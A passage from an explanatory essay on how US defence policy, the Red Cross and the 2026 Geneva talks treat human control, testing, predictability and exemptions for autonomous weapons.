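| Known error rates | Realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts | Which rates are acceptable |
| Users who can predict the weapon | Training, clear displays, and doctrine that covers the weapon's limitations | How well users must be able to predict it |
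| No untested changes | New tests after changes, and a new senior review after substantial ones | Which changes are substantial |
| A way to stop it | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Whether anyone must be able to stop a given attack |
| A named person | Senior officials approve the weapon, and its users take appropriate care | Who answers for the limits on a particular mission |

The figures are missing partly by design. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's aims. It also makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. One threshold could hardly suit both a gun in mid-ocean and a drone over a town. But without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether a weapon passed a demanding test or an easy one.

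The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram weapons that use AI. Reprogramming lets them correct faults, but after each correction the weapon in the field is no longer the version they tested. The criterion about changes therefore allows engineers to alter the software, as long as nobody uses an altered version until someone has tested it.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent. Congress has legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

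Many automatic defences don't need the senior review. The directive exempts "operator-supervised" weapons that attack only objects and that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or very large attacks. These conditions are similar to those that made the frigate's gun an easy case. But the exemption also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where there is less reason to accept a risk to other people because there is no crew to protect.

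The exemption doesn't fit the fastest guns very well either. Just Security roughly equates operator-supervised weapons with having a human on the loop. The directive defines these weapons as designed to let an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But if a gun destroys a friendly jet within three seconds, the damage occurs before anyone can react.

Human Rights Watch complained that the 2023 version repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from 2012 instead of clarifying it. The phrase doesn't require anyone to be able to intervene in each attack, so American policy is compatible with rejecting premise (2).

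### Pressure to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive, so a newer version may have superseded these requirements. The memorandum calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon that nobody can reach after launch would fail a strict reading of this definition, but a looser reading would allow the army to take corrective action by changing the weapon before its next mission.

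Under the memorandum, the armed forces must also adopt AI faster. A week after it appeared, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing would affect almost every criterion on the list, because it leaves less evidence about errors and less time for crews to learn how the weapon behaves.

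Other American documents point towards less human involvement. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Switching on a weapon for a week could count as one such decision, so the official's statement could be true even if nobody approved anything else that week.

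Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March 2026 after Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". The dispute was about what a contract should permit, so it doesn't show how often a model would choose the wrong target. Reliability would still matter under a lawful-use clause, because it would be unlawful to use a weapon in surroundings where it can't tell soldiers from civilians well enough.

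According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but said that people must have confidence that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Justifying that confidence would require measuring error rates and testing whether crews can predict what the weapon will do.

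### The Red Cross's limits and the Geneva talks

The Red Cross has proposed limits more specific than the American formula. In 2021 it recommended restricting the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, the duration, area and scale of its use, and the situations in which people may use it, for example by keeping it to places without civilians. It also asked for human supervision, so that people can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. After the review conference in November 2026 it again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and for restrictions on the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

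Most of this matches the criteria about limits and predictability. The Red Cross is stricter about supervision, because it doesn't clearly let a weapon's users argue that nobody needs to be able to stop it. Its ban on targeting people also goes beyond the question of control. A Korean sentry gun with a small, well-marked area, a trained crew and a low error rate might meet all six criteria, but the Red Cross would still prohibit its autonomous mode. The frigate's gun over clear water would fit the limits on targets and surroundings, though it is debatable whether anyone could intervene in time.

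The Geneva experts' phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", usefully allows for differences between places. The same gun needs more human involvement under an air corridor than in closed airspace, so a single rule would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But the phrase doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, or whether people must be able to intervene during an attack. States can therefore accept the phrase while disagreeing about premise (2).

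Armed forces have a similar problem with their own formulas. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. It offers five draft procedures for military units because formal doctrine has yet to supply any. An officer about to switch on a weapon needs such a procedure more than a general phrase, because she has to know which facts to check and when to switch the weapon off.

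Before the review conference, the expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews. On 21 November 2026, the conference agreed a two-year mandate for the group, which includes recommending the instrument's legal form. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to one was "still open".

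Support for negotiations is wide but uneven. The Red Cross pointed to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiating a binding text. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of those three could block a binding protocol when the experts report.
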